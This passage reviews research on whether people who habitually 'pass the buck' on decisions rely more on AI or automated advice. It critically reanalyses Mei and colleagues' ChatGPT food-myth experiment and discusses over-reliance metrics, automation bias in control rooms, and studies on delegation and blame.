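The MDMQ's own scales also overlap, and many people who say they pass the buck also say they panic and delay. In Portugal, buckpassing correlated at .70 with hypervigilance and .69 with procrastination. In Spain, the correlations were lower, at .41 and .46. The scales are still statistically distinct, since a four-scale model fitted the Portuguese answers far better than a one-scale model.

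The overlap may arise partly from how the items were assigned to scales. In Janis and Mann's conflict theory, loss of hope separates defensive avoidance, which includes buckpassing, from hypervigilance. Yet among its sample items, UBC Sauder's *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire* lists pessimism about finding a good solution under hypervigilance. A person who passes the buck because they have lost hope will therefore also gain points for hypervigilance.

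This makes it risky to study buckpassing on its own. Filipe and colleagues asked people how they usually feel when making an important decision, and buckpassing correlated at .51 with negative feelings such as fear and nervousness. When they analysed all four scales together, along with age and gender, buckpassing had a weight of only .13, compared with .42 for hypervigilance. Most of the apparent link between buckpassing and negative feelings came from what buckpassing shares with the other scales. An experiment on reliance that analysed only buckpassing could likewise attribute to it a link that comes mostly from what the scales share.

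Buckpassing may also be hard to separate from low confidence. It correlated at −.68 with people's confidence in themselves as decision-makers, and unlike the link with negative feelings, this one remained substantial when the analysis included the other scales. If buckpassers rely more on machines, they may do so because they doubt their own judgement, rather than because they want to escape responsibility.

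Vigilance, by contrast, is almost unrelated to buckpassing, with correlations of −.09 in Portugal and −.15 in Spain. People who describe themselves as careful are nearly as likely as others to say that they leave decisions to someone else. This may be because they handle different decisions differently, or because almost everyone claims to be careful when asked. The Portuguese sample averaged 9.85 out of 12 on vigilance, and the item about considering all the alternatives averaged 1.82 out of 2. When most people score near the top of a scale, it can't distinguish the very careful from the fairly careful. People also have reason to understate buckpassing, because few would want an employer to read that they dislike responsibility.

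Mislabelled items add to the confusion between hypervigilance and procrastination, but they do not affect buckpassing. Filipe and colleagues print the items for these two scales under each other's headings, and both Spanish papers illustrate each scale with an item from the other. In the Portuguese study, the error seems confined to the table, because the item averages add up to the published scale averages once the headings are switched back.

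### From answers to behaviour

A decision style, unlike a mood, should be fairly stable over time. There is little evidence on this. *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* cites a correlation of .69 between scores one month apart, but only for the procrastination scale. That is moderate stability over a short period, and it may not apply to buckpassing.

The same study compared buckpassing scores with choices. Its 312 participants, nearly all students, read eight versions of an everyday scenario, such as choosing between two internships. Each time they could take either option, postpone the decision or reject both. Buckpassing correlated at .10 with postponing and −.09 with rejecting, and neither correlation was statistically significant. It did correlate at .20 with how difficult people found the choices.

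The study was not a fair test of buckpassing, because nobody in the scenarios could take over the decision. It is more informative about how much any decision style could explain. Stable differences between people accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in postponing, and the rest came from differences between each person's own choices. The researchers made the situations differ sharply, which increases the share due to circumstances. People postponed 24% of decisions when the deadline was distant and 2% when it was close. But real alarms also differ sharply in urgency and stakes.

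*Thinking Styles and Decision Making* (Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues, 2016) combined 89 samples, with 17,704 participants in total, to estimate how well self-reported styles predict performance. People who described themselves as reflective thinkers did slightly better on decision tasks with correct answers, with an average correlation of .11. If participants were split into halves by how reflective they were, about 53 or 54 of every 100 people in the more reflective half would score above the median, compared with 46 or 47 in the other half. Correlations reached .29 when the task suited the style. Time pressure weakened the benefit of reflection.

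The meta-analysis covers preferences for reflection or intuition, which are a different kind of style from buckpassing, so it can't show how strongly buckpassing affects reliance on machines. It does suggest that a short questionnaire on decision style will correlate with behaviour at around .1 in general, and perhaps .3 in a situation that brings the style out. The correlation of .10 in the vignette study is almost exactly the general figure, so it may have fallen short of statistical significance mainly because the study had too few participants.

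A study needs about 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .11, and about 90 for a correlation of .29. A simulator experiment with a few dozen pilots or operators would probably miss either one. The experiment by Mei and colleagues, with 810 participants, was large enough to detect both.

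## What each style predicts at each step of taking advice

A correlation between buckpassing and reliance is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted as reliance. An operator can rely on a machine by asking for its advice, accepting that advice unchecked, giving up her own judgement for it, or assuming that all is well because no alarm has sounded. Her decision style may affect only some of these steps.

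### Asking, checking, adopting and noticing

Asking for advice matters where advice is optional. Mei and colleagues measured this step by recording whether participants clicked to see ChatGPT's verdict on each food statement. The step is often absent in monitoring jobs, because the alarm appears whether or not anyone wanted it.

Checking means comparing the advice with other evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured checking in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, where an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants had to click to see the tank levels, flow meters and history graphs that could confirm a diagnosis, and each appeared for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to test most diagnoses, so the clicks showed whether a participant had opened everything they needed.

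In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, and only a minority of those who had opened all the necessary readings followed it. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways people make a commission error: they open too little of the evidence, discount evidence that contradicts the aid, or look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. The third, "looking but not seeing", fits neither the weak nor the strong automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, because the person consults the evidence but never becomes aware of the conflict.

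Eye-tracking comes closer to showing what people take in. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 people with clinical training whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each of the 24 X-rays came with an AI recommendation, and six recommendations were wrong. The researchers counted how often each person's gaze moved between the recommendation and the X-ray, and timed how long it stayed on the X-ray. Half the participants could open a card telling them where on the image to look. When the AI was wrong, this half looked back and forth more often and spent longer on the X-ray.

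Simple measures of checking can give conflicting results. *Check the box!* reports time, clicks and pages visited in an experiment on AI-based hiring. On one level of the system, participants who had heard about possible system errors spent an average of 121 seconds, compared with 234 in the control group, but they clicked more, 33 times compared with 28. Individuals varied widely, so neither difference is strong evidence on its own, but a researcher who measured only time would have concluded that the warning made people less careful.

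Adopting means ending up with the machine's answer, and noticing means spotting a fault that the machine did not report. Researchers such as Skitka measure noticing by counting missed faults that triggered no alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* gives a reason to keep the two steps apart. In the study, 24 participants ran a process-control simulation. During training, some experienced faults that the aid failed to report, while others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing the missed faults reduced later omission errors but not commission errors. With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

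### Why agreement is not reliance

The simplest measure of adoption is agreement, the share of final answers that match the machine's, but it includes matches that occur by coincidence. Participants in the experiment by Mei and colleagues agreed with ChatGPT on about 83% of statements when they had looked at its verdict, and on 67% when they had not. The 67% is coincidence, because participants could not rely on a verdict they had not seen. The 16-point difference is also an unreliable measure of influence, because participants chose when to look and may have looked mostly when they were unsure.

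Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by defining reliance as a conditional probability:

Reliance = Pr(final choice = machine's advice | machine's advice ≠ person's own judgement)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an operator classifies 200 alarms as real or false, then sees the machine's answers. She disagrees with 40 of them and switches to the machine's answer on 30 of those. Her reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, while her final agreement is 190 out of 200, or 95%. A colleague who disagreed on the same 40 and never switched would have zero reliance but 80% agreement.

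A reliance rate of 75% can be good or bad. If the machine was right in 28 of 40 disagreements and wrong in 12, a discerning operator might follow it in all 28 cases where it was right and in two where it was wrong. An undiscerning operator might follow it in 18 cases where it was right and in all 12 where it was wrong. Both switched to the machine's answer 30 times, but the undiscerning operator did so every time her own answer was correct. Following advice therefore counts as over-reliance only when the advice is wrong.

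Researchers also use different denominators to calculate over-reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses "relative self-reliance", the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person rightly did not follow the advice. This is 83% for the discerning operator and zero for the undiscerning one, so their over-reliance is 17% and 100%. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance divides by all 40 disagreements, which gives 5% and 30%. A reader comparing studies could mistake 100% and 30% for different behaviour, although both describe the undiscerning operator.

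Guo and colleagues count people as over-reliant only to the extent that they follow an AI more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They object to the usual definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they should follow it more, even though most of their losses can come from accepting its wrong advice. Guo and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of loss, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it in the wrong cases. If the discerning and undiscerning operators saw the same alarms, the whole difference between them would be of the second kind.

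This is a fairer way to judge the operator, but a plant's safety still depends on how many of the machine's wrong recommendations she accepts, so that count remains necessary. Separating the losses also helps us study decision styles, because buckpassing should make people follow the machine more often, while vigilance should mainly help them choose when to follow it.

The usual experimental designs cannot measure every step. When participants must answer before they see the advice, researchers can calculate reliance but cannot tell who would have asked for advice. Mei and colleagues made the advice optional, so they could measure who asked for it, but they did not record a first answer to compare with the final one. Requiring a first answer may also weaken the effect of buckpassing, because it makes people make a decision they would rather leave to someone else.

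### Predictions for each style

The prediction that buckpassers will rely on AI assumes that a machine can take the place of another person. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same assumption by classing reliance on an AI recommendation as delegation, alongside handing a decision to a spouse or colleague. This classification is not evidence that buckpassers themselves see a machine as a substitute for a person.

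Mei and colleagues stated nine predictions, three each for vigilance, hypervigilance and buckpassing. They left out procrastination because testing it would have meant giving participants potentially unlimited time. In the table, "stated" marks their predictions and "inferred" marks others that follow from conflict theory. Their predictions about checking are about how long people spend on the AI's explanations, and those about adopting are about how much people say they relied on the AI.

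| Style | Asking | Checking | Adopting | Noticing unreported faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | More (stated) | Longer (stated) | Less reliance (stated); less wrong advice followed (inferred) | Little difference (inferred) |
| Hypervigilance | More (stated) | Shorter (stated); many screens opened (inferred) | More reliance (stated) | More missed during an alarm (inferred) |
| Buckpassing | More (stated) | Shorter (stated) | More reliance (stated) | Little difference (inferred) |
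| Procrastination | Later (inferred) | Later (inferred) | Depends on what happens without a response (inferred) | Little difference, but slower to act (inferred) |

Mei and colleagues expected vigilant people to look at the AI's verdict even when they already had an answer, because they like to gather information. They also expected them to rely on it less, because they tend to be more confident in their own decisions. Conflict theory supports the second expectation less, because vigilant people take expert advice into account, and a careful check will usually confirm the advice of a machine that is usually right. A safer prediction is that vigilant people follow wrong advice less often, however much they rely on the AI overall.

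Hypervigilant operators will probably ask the AI for advice quickly, read little and accept its recommendation. *Assessing key soft skills in organizational contexts* describes hypervigilant people as adopting hasty solutions, and the recommendation offers one. These operators may also open many screens, so a researcher who counts clicks could mistake them for careful ones. While struggling with one alarm, they may miss a separate fault that has not triggered an alarm.

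Buckpassers would probably ask for advice to avoid deciding, so they have little reason to study the explanation. Gendler and colleagues add that people in defensive avoidance ignore some available information and rationalize away what others force on them. A buckpassing operator who does see a normal gauge reading might therefore decide that the gauge is faulty. If so, making her look at the evidence would not be enough to prevent the error.

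*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) includes inappropriate delegation in its definition of over-reliance, which fits buckpassing well. But it also describes over-reliance as typically unintentional, with no aim of offloading responsibility. A buckpasser does intend to offload the decision, though presumably not to accept a wrong answer. If the paper is right about the typical case, buckpassing can explain only part of over-reliance.

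The prediction for procrastination depends on the system's design. One of the aids that Manzey and colleagues tested carried out its repair plan only if the operator confirmed it. They also describe an aid from an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) that went ahead unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. An operator who puts off responding delays the repair with the first aid and allows it with the second, without deciding in either case. Reading time is also a poor measure for her, because she may leave an explanation open while she does something else.

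The predictions about noticing are the weakest in the table, because an operator who hasn't noticed a fault has no decision to make about it. A buckpasser might avoid looking for faults because finding one would require a decision, but inattention over a long watch could easily matter more.

Other styles lead to some of the same predictions. According to *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), "minimizers", who want to spend as little effort as possible on a decision, might accept the first adequate suggestion from a language model and over-rely on it. A minimizer and a buckpasser would both check briefly and accept quickly, but only the buckpasser should check even less when the stakes rise, so raising the stakes could tell them apart.

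### When buckpassers might rely less on the machine

A buckpasser wants to avoid making the decision and may do so by accepting the machine's advice or, if a supervisor is on duty, by handing over the case without using the advice. Participants in the experiment by Mei and colleagues had no supervisor to turn to. If researchers record only "accept" and "reject", handing over a case may look like independence from the machine, so they need to offer and count handovers as a third response.

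She may also let the alarm expire without responding, since high buckpassing scores partly reflect a general tendency to avoid decisions. If the alarm was correct, her failure to respond would count as under-reliance.

Or she may refuse the machine's advice because a machine cannot take responsibility. If her employer will blame her for the result either way, following the advice does not relieve her of responsibility for the decision. She might then prefer a colleague's opinion or a written rule, even if the machine is more accurate than either.

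A high buckpassing score is therefore most likely to predict more reliance on the machine when the operator is alone, the alarm will not stop until she responds, and her employer accepts following the system as an excuse. If she can reach a supervisor and has no such excuse, a high score could predict less reliance.

### How much checking matters

Even a large difference in checking can be hard to see in a log of accepted recommendations. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. All of these figures are invented. Suppose also that monitors choose which cases to check at random, accept everything they don't check, and never reject a correct recommendation. The number of wrong recommendations they accept is then:

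Wrong recommendations accepted = wrong recommendations × (1 − share checked × share caught)

A monitor who checks 90% of cases catches 36 of the 50 errors and accepts the other 14. One who checks 60% catches 24 and accepts 26. The table repeats the calculation for a machine that makes only five errors in 1,000.

| Errors by the machine | Share of cases checked | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Agreement with the machine |
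|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 36 | 14 | 96.4% |
| 50 | 60% | 24 | 26 | 97.6% |
| 5 | 90% | 3.6 | 1.4 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 99.8% |

With either machine, the monitor who checks less accepts nearly twice as many errors, but agreement rises by about one percentage point or less, so an employer who looked only at agreement would hardly notice the difference.

Each check also catches fewer errors on average when the machine is better. With 50 errors, the more careful monitor does 300 extra checks and catches 12 more errors, or one for every 25 extra checks. With five errors, she needs 250 extra checks to catch one more. Checking less may then be sensible, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. Even if the better machine led her to check only 30% of cases, she would accept 3.8 errors, fewer than the 14 she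 accepted from the worse machine while checking 90%.

The quality of the checks matters as well as their number. If a monitor checks 90% of cases but looks without seeing, and so catches only 40% of the errors in the cases she checks, she will accept 32 of the 50 errors. That is more than the 26 accepted by the monitor who checks 60% of cases properly. None of these checks would reveal a fault for which the machine made no recommendation.

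A decision-style questionnaire could probably predict only a much smaller gap than the one between 90% and 60%. If monitors with high buckpassing scores checked 85% of cases and the others checked 90%, they would accept 16 of the 50 errors instead of 14.

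## The direct test of buckpassing and AI reliance

Only one published experiment appears to have measured people's buckpassing with the MDMQ and then recorded what they did with an AI's advice. Mei and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in May 2025 and revised it in January 2026. The final version is in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, which published it on March 2, 2026, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the paper.

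### Ten statements about food

The participants were volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where anyone can take part in a study without signing up. The researchers advertised the study with the question "What is your decision-making style?" and promised personal results. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 917 people took part. The researchers excluded 107, mostly for finishing suspiciously fast or slowly or for giving unusable answers. The remaining 810 came from 69 countries and were 31 years old on average.

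Participants imagined that their manager wanted a nutrition pamphlet for a children's health organisation. They judged whether each of ten statements, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two" (a myth), was a fact or a myth. They could answer straight away or click to see ChatGPT's verdict. After seeing the verdict, they could give their own answer, press a button to adopt ChatGPT's, or open a short explanation first. They were told that the AI could be wrong and that using it was up to them.

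Participants saw prepared ChatGPT verdicts instead of chatting with it live. The researchers had collected its verdicts on 30 statements in July 2023, and three were wrong. They reversed six of the correct verdicts and had ChatGPT write arguments for the false answers. Each participant then received six statements with a correct verdict and four with a wrong one, so the AI advice in the experiment was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 10% for ChatGPT's original verdicts.

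Participants also answered the MDMQ items for vigilance, hypervigilance and buckpassing. Their average buckpassing score was 4.56 out of 12 (standard deviation 3.03), which is between the Portuguese and Spanish averages.

### Four predictions out of nine

Mei and colleagues preregistered the study, and four of their nine predictions held.

| Style | Looking at the verdict | Time on explanations | Self-reported reliance |
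|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Predicted more; no effect | Predicted longer; held | Predicted lower; no effect |
| Hypervigilance | Predicted more; no effect | Predicted shorter; no effect | Predicted higher; no effect |
| Buckpassing | Predicted more; held | Predicted shorter; held | Predicted higher; held |

On average, participants looked at the AI's verdict for 30% of the statements. Those who scored more than one standard deviation below the average on buckpassing looked for 25% of the statements, compared with 33% for those more than one standard deviation above it. In a regression that included all three styles, the coefficient for buckpassing was 0.062, so each extra point on the scale raised the odds of looking by about 6%.

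When the researchers also adjusted for age, education, self-rated knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the coefficient fell to 0.048 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The drop is small compared with the standard error of 0.025, so the two results are closer than their significance levels suggest. It is unclear which analysis is the better test. Someone who looks because they know little about nutrition is not passing the buck, which is a reason to adjust for self-rated knowledge. But habitual buckpassers may rate their own knowledge too low, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured.

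Decision style did not predict whether people opened the explanations. Among those who did, each extra point of buckpassing was associated with answering 0.4 seconds sooner, and each extra point of vigilance with answering 0.53 seconds later. For either style, moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above changes the time by about 2.4 seconds, compared with an average time of about 14 seconds. This time ran from opening the explanation to giving the final answer, so it included hesitation as well as reading. People who said they knew less than average about nutrition took about four seconds longer than those who said they knew more, perhaps because they found the question harder.

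After the task, participants rated how much they had relied on the AI, from 1 ("Didn't rely on it at all") to 5 ("I relied on it all the time"). Among low scorers on buckpassing, 12% chose 4 or 5, compared with 20% of high scorers. The odds ratio was 1.09, so each extra point on the buckpassing scale was associated with 9% higher odds of a higher reliance rating. This is the only one of the four results that remains significant if we divide the usual 5% threshold by nine to account for the nine tests.

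It is also the result most open to doubt about what it measures. People who describe themselves as leaving decisions to others may describe their use of the AI in the same way, whatever they actually did. Participants also answered seven of the 17 style items after the task, when they could have had their use of the AI in mind. Hardly anyone pressed the button for adopting the AI's verdict, which was the closest thing in the experiment to handing over a decision. Mei and colleagues suspect that the layout was confusing or that people wanted to feel they were making the final decision themselves.

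### Why hypervigilance had no effect

Mei and colleagues suggest that vigilance and hypervigilance may not have predicted looking because their scores varied less than buckpassing scores. This is plausible for vigilance, where the average was 9.41 out of 12 and many people scored near the top. But it does not fit hypervigilance, where the standard deviation was 2.61 on a scale with a maximum of 10, about the same share of the scale as for buckpassing.

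The overlap between the styles is a better explanation. Hypervigilance and buckpassing correlated at .59, and the regression estimated each style's association with AI use while holding the others constant. The null result therefore means that among people with equal buckpassing scores, those who scored higher on hypervigilance did not use the AI more often. Hypervigilant people as a group may still have used it more than others.

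The task also had no deadline, so participants had little reason to feel the time pressure that leads to hypervigilance.

### How much of the looking does style explain?

The regression covers 8,100 decisions about whether to look, ten per participant. The three style scores together explain 0.6% of the variation in those decisions. The model explains 47% when the typical rate of looking can also vary by participant and statement.

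Participants differed a great deal in how often they looked, from never to every time, and decision style explained very little of this variation. The model estimates a rate for each person but doesn't identify its cause, which could be curiosity, impatience, trust in ChatGPT or anything else that stayed the same over the ten statements. The 47% also includes differences between statements, which the published figures don't separate from differences between people. Adding age, education, knowledge and opinion of AI raised the share explained by measured characteristics to only 3.3%.

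The 0.6% figure doesn't make buckpassing unimportant, because a single yes-or-no choice is hard to predict from any trait and a slight tendency adds up over many choices. It is therefore useful to compare people's overall rates of looking. These had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so the 8-point gap between low and high scorers is about 0.3 standard deviations. Because the two groups are at opposite ends of the buckpassing scale, this corresponds to a correlation of only about .1, which is also the average that Phillips and colleagues found between thinking styles and performance. Mei and colleagues call the difference a "small to medium effect", but comparing the extremes leaves out the middle two-thirds of participants and makes the link look stronger than it is.

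Self-rated knowledge mattered much more than buckpassing. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average looked at the AI's opinion more often than those who rated it above average, with a coefficient of 0.594. In the same analysis, buckpassing scores would have to differ by 12 points, the full range of the scale, to make as much difference. People with a graduate education also looked more often, although they had the lowest buckpassing scores of the three education groups. Asking an AI for its opinion is therefore weak evidence by itself that someone wants to avoid a decision.

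### What the extra looking might cost

Participants judged 70% of the statements correctly. Their accuracy depended on whether they had looked at the AI's verdict and whether the verdict was right.

| AI's verdict | Accuracy of those who looked | Accuracy of those who did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (6 of 10 statements) | 90% | 84% | +6 points |
| Wrong (4 of 10 statements) | 23% | 57% | −34 points |

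Suppose for a moment that looking caused these differences. Averaged over the ten statements, the change in accuracy from looking would be:

0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 34 = −10 points

High scorers on buckpassing looked at 8% more of the statements than low scorers did, so their overall accuracy should be lower by 8% of 10 points, or 0.8 points. That is one extra mistake in every 125 statements. The actual gap was larger, with high scorers 68% accurate and low scorers 71%, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles.

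The effect of looking on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If its error rate is *e*, looking changes accuracy by 6 × (1 − *e*) − 34 × *e*, or 6 − 40*e*, points on average. This is zero at an error rate of 15%, negative above it and positive below it. ChatGPT's own error rate on the 30 statements was 10%. At that rate, looking would add 2 points, and the high scorers' extra looking would make them very slightly more accurate than the low scorers. The researchers had good reason to include more wrong advice, since they needed enough of it to study, but results at a 40% error rate don't show that buckpassers are worse off with a real system. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes on such statements than ChatGPT did in 2023.

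Like the agreement rates, these figures are not a reliable estimate of what looking does. Participants who looked because they were unsure would have got more answers wrong with or without the AI. Consider an extreme case in which everyone who looked would otherwise have guessed and been right half the time. A right verdict would then have raised their accuracy from 50% to 90%, and a wrong one would have lowered it from 50% to 23%. The average change would be:

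0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 27 = +13 points

On this assumption, looking helped even when the AI was wrong 40% of the time, and the high scorers' extra looking made them about one point more accurate. The true effect is probably somewhere between the results of the two calculations, so the experiment does not even show whether looking more often helped or harmed buckpassers.

The statements with wrong verdicts were also harder. Even people who never saw the verdicts got 84% right when the AI was right and 57% when it was wrong. Each statement always came with the same verdict, so the experiment could not compare right and wrong advice on the same statement. A future experiment could assign the verdicts at random and show them to a random half of the participants, whether or not they asked.

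### Did buckpassers over-rely?

Buckpassers could accept more wrong advice than other people either because they look at more advice or because they are more likely to follow the advice they see.

There is some evidence that people who score high on buckpassing look at more AI advice. Mei and colleagues' group counts work out to 132 high scorers and 139 low scorers. The high scorers looked at 178 of the 528 wrong verdicts available to them (34%), and the low scorers looked at 150 of 556 (27%).

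There is no good evidence that people who score high on buckpassing are more likely to follow the AI's verdict once they see it. Mei and colleagues report that high scorers tended to be less accurate than low scorers when both saw wrong verdicts (45% versus 49%), but that the difference was not significant. These figures can't be only for people who saw wrong verdicts, because those people were correct just 23% of the time on average. The figures make sense if they cover every statement with a wrong verdict, including those where the participant never looked at it. Combined with the figures for right verdicts (84% and 85%), they then give the overall accuracies of 68% and 71%. If so, about 2 of the 4 points between high and low scorers would come from high scorers looking more often, even if both groups were equally likely to follow the verdicts they saw.

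The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups were equally likely to follow wrong advice. With groups of 178 and 150 cases, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 13 percentage points or more, and the true threshold is higher because each person contributed several cases. This experiment would probably have missed a five-point gap, which would be large enough to matter in a control room.

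This is the study's most important limit for monitoring. The experiment's clearest behavioural result is that buckpassers look at the recommendation more often, but operators see alarms without asking for them. Any difference in commission errors between buckpassers and their colleagues must therefore come from what they do after seeing the recommendation.

The shorter time on explanations is more relevant, because an operator can also skim. But Mei and colleagues found no link between any of the three styles and accuracy, so the extra seconds vigilant people spent did not measurably help. This may be because the explanations were a poor way to check the verdicts. When a verdict was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer, and participants had no instruments or other evidence to check it against. Careful reading could even have made a false verdict more convincing.

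Mei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw firm conclusions about buckpassing and decision performance, and they call for research on whether buckpassers over-rely on AI. They are also careful to write "reported reliance" in the journal abstract. But elsewhere they describe buckpassers as "more susceptible to inaccurate information generated by AI", and *Enterprise AI Analysis* repeats this as a finding and uses it to promote tailored AI systems. The data support only the narrower claim that buckpassers looked at the AI's verdicts somewhat more often, spent slightly less time on its explanations, and said they relied on it more.

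### From food myths to control rooms

Nothing bad happened to participants who called a myth a fact. The pamphlet was imaginary, and at the end they learned which answers were wrong. Janis and Mann warned that their theory might not apply to hypothetical, low-stress choices like these. If buckpassing is a response to stress, its link with reliance should be stronger when a wrong decision could wreck a generating unit, and the experiment may have underestimated that link.

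But the participants may not have been passing the buck in the theory's sense. Mei and colleagues suggest that buckpassers may have turned to the AI for relief from stress, or because they lacked confidence in their own decisions. The researchers measured neither stress nor confidence during the task, so they can't tell these explanations apart. If low confidence explains the reliance, raising the stakes might not strengthen the link between buckpassing and reliance, and better training in the subject could weaken it.

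The AI also gave a verdict on every statement, so participants never had to notice a problem that it had failed to report. The experiment therefore did not test omission errors. Each person made only ten judgements, in about nine minutes, which is too short to show what happens late in a shift.

The sample differs from a workforce of monitors in ways that affect buckpassing. Many participants were under 18 (106 in one of the paper's tables, 155 in another). In the second table, their average buckpassing score is 5.59, compared with 3.03 for people aged 45 to 54. Participants also volunteered for a study about their own decision style, which may have attracted people who found decisions difficult or were unusually curious about them. Trained operators would know far more about their plant than most volunteers know about nutrition, and in this experiment people who thought they knew more looked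 at the AI less.

### The nearest other evidence

Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or reanalysed its data. *Age, Anger, and Gratitude* (Leon, Weidemann and Bailey, 2025) is similar in one respect, because it measured people's use of advice alongside the dependent and avoidant styles, both of which overlap with buckpassing. However, the advice did not come from an AI, and the study focused mainly on age and emotion.

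They asked 132 Australian adults to estimate how many coins were in each of 12 jars. Later the participants saw the same jars again with their first estimate and a piece of advice, and gave a final estimate. The advice was always within 5% of the correct number, but nobody told them this or who it came from. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

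A person who first guesses 100 coins, sees advice of 150 and settles on 130 has moved their estimate 30 of the 50 coins towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight can measure partial influence, which a choice between fact and myth cannot.

None of the five decision styles on the General Decision-Making Style scale correlated significantly with the weight people gave to advice. Only their ratings of its accuracy did. People with a more dependent or more rational style rated the advice as more accurate. Dependent people may therefore have a higher opinion of advice without following it noticeably more.

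Leon and colleagues' result doesn't contradict that of Mei and colleagues. Leon and colleagues gave everyone the advice, so they measured whether people adopted it, not whether they asked for it. Their sample of 132 people was also too small to rule out a weak link. If the true correlation were .1, a study of that size would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Because the advice was anonymous, a buckpasser had nobody to hand the decision to. Participants also had little reason to pass the buck, since nobody would blame them for a wrong guess about a jar of coins.

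## Whether a machine can take the blame

In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, people with high buckpassing scores said they relied more on the AI, but the researchers could not tell what these people gained from it. Someone who hands over a decision may want to avoid the effort of making it, regret over a bad choice, or blame from other people. Regret and blame both depend on being responsible for the decision, which is what a buckpasser wants to escape. A machine can reduce the effort, but it is less clear whether it can relieve the person of responsibility.

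No published experiment appears to have compared these wishes in people with known buckpassing scores. The experiments on delegation and accountability were on people in general, so applying their results to habitual buckpassers is an inference.

### Effort, regret and blame

Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) ran a large experiment on when people give up the right to choose. Participants were more willing to do so when they were less sure what they would choose, apparently because it let them avoid making a decision. They may have wanted to avoid the work of comparing the options, or the discomfort of being torn between them. Someone who only wants to save work can hand the decision to anything that produces an answer, such as a coin toss.

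Regret, unlike disappointment, depends on who chose. A diner who dislikes her meal is disappointed whoever ordered it, but she regrets the order only if she made it herself. In *Delegating Decisions* (2017), Steffel and Williams reported eight experiments in which people were more likely to delegate difficult decisions. Expected disappointment and expected regret both contributed, but only expected regret led directly to delegation. People delegated difficult decisions whether or not the decisions were important, whereas someone who only wanted to save effort should mainly delegate unimportant ones.

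The delegate's expertise didn't matter either. This suggests a way to test why people agree with the questionnaire item about letting better-informed people decide. Once they learn that a machine is less accurate than they are, people who agree out of respect for expertise should stop using it, while those who want to escape responsibility may continue.

People feel less responsible for a choice they delegate, but they still feel some responsibility. In a pilot study, Steffel and Williams had 196 people rank 14 ice cream flavours, then told them that only their fourth and fifth choices were available. Participants imagined either choosing a flavour themselves or letting the server choose, and then disliking it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 when they had chosen and 4.52 when the server had. They rated the server's responsibility at 1.69 when they had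 chosen and 3.27 when the server had, so they still held themselves more responsible than the server for a flavour the server had picked.

Avoiding blame from others is another motive for passing the buck. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments that Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham published in 2016. In one, participants imagined that either they or their boss needed a hotel room, and that they could let an office manager choose it. They were more likely to delegate the choice when the room was for the boss, especially if the only options were unappealing two-star hotels. Across the experiments, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves.

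In a follow-up, participants who were told the boss would know who had picked the hotel delegated more often than those told the boss would not, which suggests that people wanted to avoid blame. But even when the boss would not know, people delegated more than when booking for themselves, because the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad night was enough. Monitors nearly always decide on behalf of passengers, patients or customers, so both motives should be stronger for them than for someone sorting food facts from myths.

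In these experiments, participants avoided delegating if they would still be officially responsible for the result. They also avoided delegating to junior colleagues, whoever was officially responsible, because they expected to get the blame anyway. They were no more willing to delay the choice or flip a coin when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves, since neither would free them of responsibility. An operator usually remains officially responsible for what she does on a machine's advice, and a monitoring system has no more authority than a junior colleague. People who mainly want to avoid blame may therefore be just as reluctant to hand decisions to a machine.

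### How much blame a delegate absorbs

Participants in the hotel experiments only imagined being blamed. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, let people punish each other with real money. They put students in groups of four and gave one student in each group, the dictator, a choice between two ways of dividing 20 points. The fair division gave everyone five. The unfair one gave nine each to the dictator and a second player, and one each to two receivers. The dictator could also let the second player choose. In some sessions, one of the receivers could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

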